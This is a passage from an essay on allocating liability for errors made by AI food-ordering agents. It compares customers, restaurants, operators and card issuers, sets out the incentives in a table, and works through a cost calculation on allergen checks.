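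That reply makes the rule fairer but harder to apply. Somebody would have to estimate how well each party could have checked the order, and an hour of an investigator's time costs more than a £14.50 bowl. Fixed rules are more practical for small orders. The operator could pay when the order differs from the customer's words, the restaurant when the food differs from the order, and the customer when they left something out. The operator would pay for small misreadings even if the customer had approved them, perhaps with a limit of three a year to discourage false claims. Careful customers would subsidise careless ones a little through higher fees, which seems a reasonable price for giving the operator a reason to improve the agent.

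### How each allocation affects the checks

Whoever bears the losses will work to reduce them, but not always by building better checks. They can also refuse the business.

| Who bears the loss | Checks they have reason to build or use | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low spending limits, careful reading of the approval screen | The operator has less reason to fix misreadings, and cautious people avoid agents |
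| Restaurant | Accurate menus, quantity limits, checks on kitchen tickets | Small restaurants block outside agents |
| Agent's operator | Comparison of each order with the request, testing, clear screens | More questions and refusals, less careful customers |
| Card issuer or bank | Verified agents, payment limits | Declined payments, and little effect on the dishes, which the bank cannot see |

American Express accepts some losses but chooses which agents it covers, which gives operators a reason to meet its standards. JPMorgan Chase instead limits its exposure by keeping agents out.

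Refund rules give too little incentive to check for allergens, whoever pays the refund. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains peanuts that the customer ruled out. If the only consequence is a £13 refund, the average cost is 0.13p per order, and a company that considers only refunds will not spend 1p on a check. If one in ten of those orders also causes £5,000 of harm, the average cost is more than 5p per order, and the check is well worth 1p. The restaurant and the operator will take that harm into account only if the injured customer can claim for it separately, or if a regulator requires the check.
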